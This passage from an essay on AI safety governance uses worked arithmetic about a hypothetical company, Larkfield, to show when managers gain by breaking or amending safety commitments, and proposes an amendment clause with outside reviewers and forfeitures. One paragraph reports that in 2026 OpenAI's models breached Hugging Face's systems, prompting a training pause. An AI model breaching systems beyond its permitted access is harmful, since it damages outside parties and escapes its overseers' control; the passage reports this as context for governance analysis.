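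An annual audit may come too late to stop a release, however. If its date is unrelated to the launch, it has about a one-in-three chance of falling within the 120 days after a breach, while Larkfield's advantage lasts. A later audit could still lead to a penalty.

Friedman (1981) explains that a penalty can be based on either the offender's gain or the victim's loss. The $500 million figure for Larkfield is the $100 million gain divided by a one-in-five chance of paying. For penalties based on harm, Friedman quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's rule, which divides the cost to society by the chance that the offender will pay. If Larkfield's early release carried a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $200 million and the penalty $1 billion. A penalty based on harm doesn't require knowing the managers' gain, which they have a reason to understate, but the chance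 of a disaster is at least as hard to estimate.

Raising a penalty is usually cheaper than catching more breaches, but managers cannot forfeit more than they own. A reviewer may also hesitate to report a minor breach if the penalty would ruin someone, so raising the penalty can reduce the chance that anyone pays it.

### How a longer delay can encourage breaches

With Larkfield's original figures, the notice period makes no difference to what selfish managers do. Even with no delay, seeking an amendment would yield $35 million, compared with $60 million for breaking the rule.

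Now suppose a better reviewer raises the chance of a penalty to 40%, so that breaking the rule yields $20 million. With a 30-day delay, amending the rule yields $22.5 million, so the managers would rather amend it than break it. If Larkfield lengthens the delay to 90 days, amending loses $2.5 million while breaking the rule still yields $20 million, so the managers break it.

This reform leaves outsiders worse off, because they could have read the proposed amendment and argued against it but may never learn of the breach. A company that lengthens its notice period should therefore strengthen its enforcement at the same time.

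### What a $1 million fine does

Suppose Larkfield had no forfeiture rule and faced only a legal fine of $1 million. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected cost of breaking the rule would be $200,000. If detection were certain, the cost would rise to $1 million, but the managers would still have $99 million left even if they paid the fine themselves.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If Larkfield has a one-in-five chance of paying, it would take 500 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the expected fine to match its gain. A court might count each day or each customer as a separate violation, but the definition is still unclear. An outsider should not assume that a fine will deter a breach just because it is a legal penalty.

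### A model amendment clause

Larkfield could replace its amendment rule and its exception with this clause:

> (1) A loosening is any new wording, test or interpretation that permits something this policy now forbids. (2) A loosening needs the consent of independent trustees, whom managers cannot appoint, pay or remove. (3) It takes effect 90 days after publication and never applies to a model whose training began before publication. (4) Only an outside reviewer may grant exceptions, each for one model and for at most 60 days. (5) The reviewer may inspect all test results and publish any breach. (6) After a breach, the company withdraws the model until it complies, and the executives responsible forfeit three years' share awards. (7) Weakening this clause counts as a loosening.

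| Part | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Managers describe a looser rule as a clarification or a better test. |
| 2 | The board replaces a blocker who disagrees. |
| 3 | Managers change the rule for a model they have already tested, or wait out the delay. |
| 4 | The chief executive declares an exception that never ends. |
| 5 | Nobody outside the company can detect or report a breach. |
| 6 | Managers keep the gain from a breach and lose little. |
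| 7 | The board repeals the protections first and raises the threshold afterward. |

Under part 3, an amendment would be worth nothing for Larkfield's finished model, so seeking one would cost the managers $15 million for no gain. If part 5 raised the chance of a penalty to 60%, the expected forfeiture would be $120 million, more than the gain from breaking the rule. Withdrawing the model would also remove some of that gain.

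The clause works only if the company's charter protects the trustees, because otherwise the board could abolish them without changing the policy. The policy must also list the events that justify an exception. The forfeiture would barely affect someone like an Anthropic founder, whose recent awards are a tiny part of their total holding, so at such a company it would have to cover older shares too.

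### What the arithmetic leaves out

Some managers sincerely care about safety and will give up money for it. In the summer of 2026, after its models breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company did not restart its largest training run until August 28. At Larkfield, a two-week delay would cost the managers about $12 million, which purely selfish managers would not give up without getting something in return. But OpenAI's pause followed a very public failure, so the company also had legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

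Damage to reputation is hard to estimate. A broken promise may drive away customers and staff, adding to the penalty, but the public does not always punish a company for weakening its rules. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Its reviewers criticized them, yet Anthropic still ranked first, with the same C+ as the previous winter. A company's reputation may suffer little if its main rivals weaken their promises too.

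The model also treats the managers as one person. At a real company, the head of sales may want the launch while the head of security fears being blamed for an accident. One dissenter can make detection much more likely by talking to the reviewer. Disagreement can also weaken a rule, because people who want the launch may need to persuade only the employee who scores the test.

Finally, nobody can measure everything that the managers gain. An outsider can partly get around this by calculating how large a gain the commitment can withstand. With Larkfield's original rule, amending pays only if the gain exceeds

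c ÷ (p × s) = 15 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25) = $120 million,

but breaking pays as soon as the gain exceeds

q × F = 0.2 × 200 = $40 million.

The commitment therefore holds only against managers who would gain less than $40 million. It is easier to judge whether their gain would exceed that figure than to estimate the gain exactly. But if a chief executive believes that humanity's future depends on Larkfield winning the race, perhaps no penalty would be large enough to deter them.
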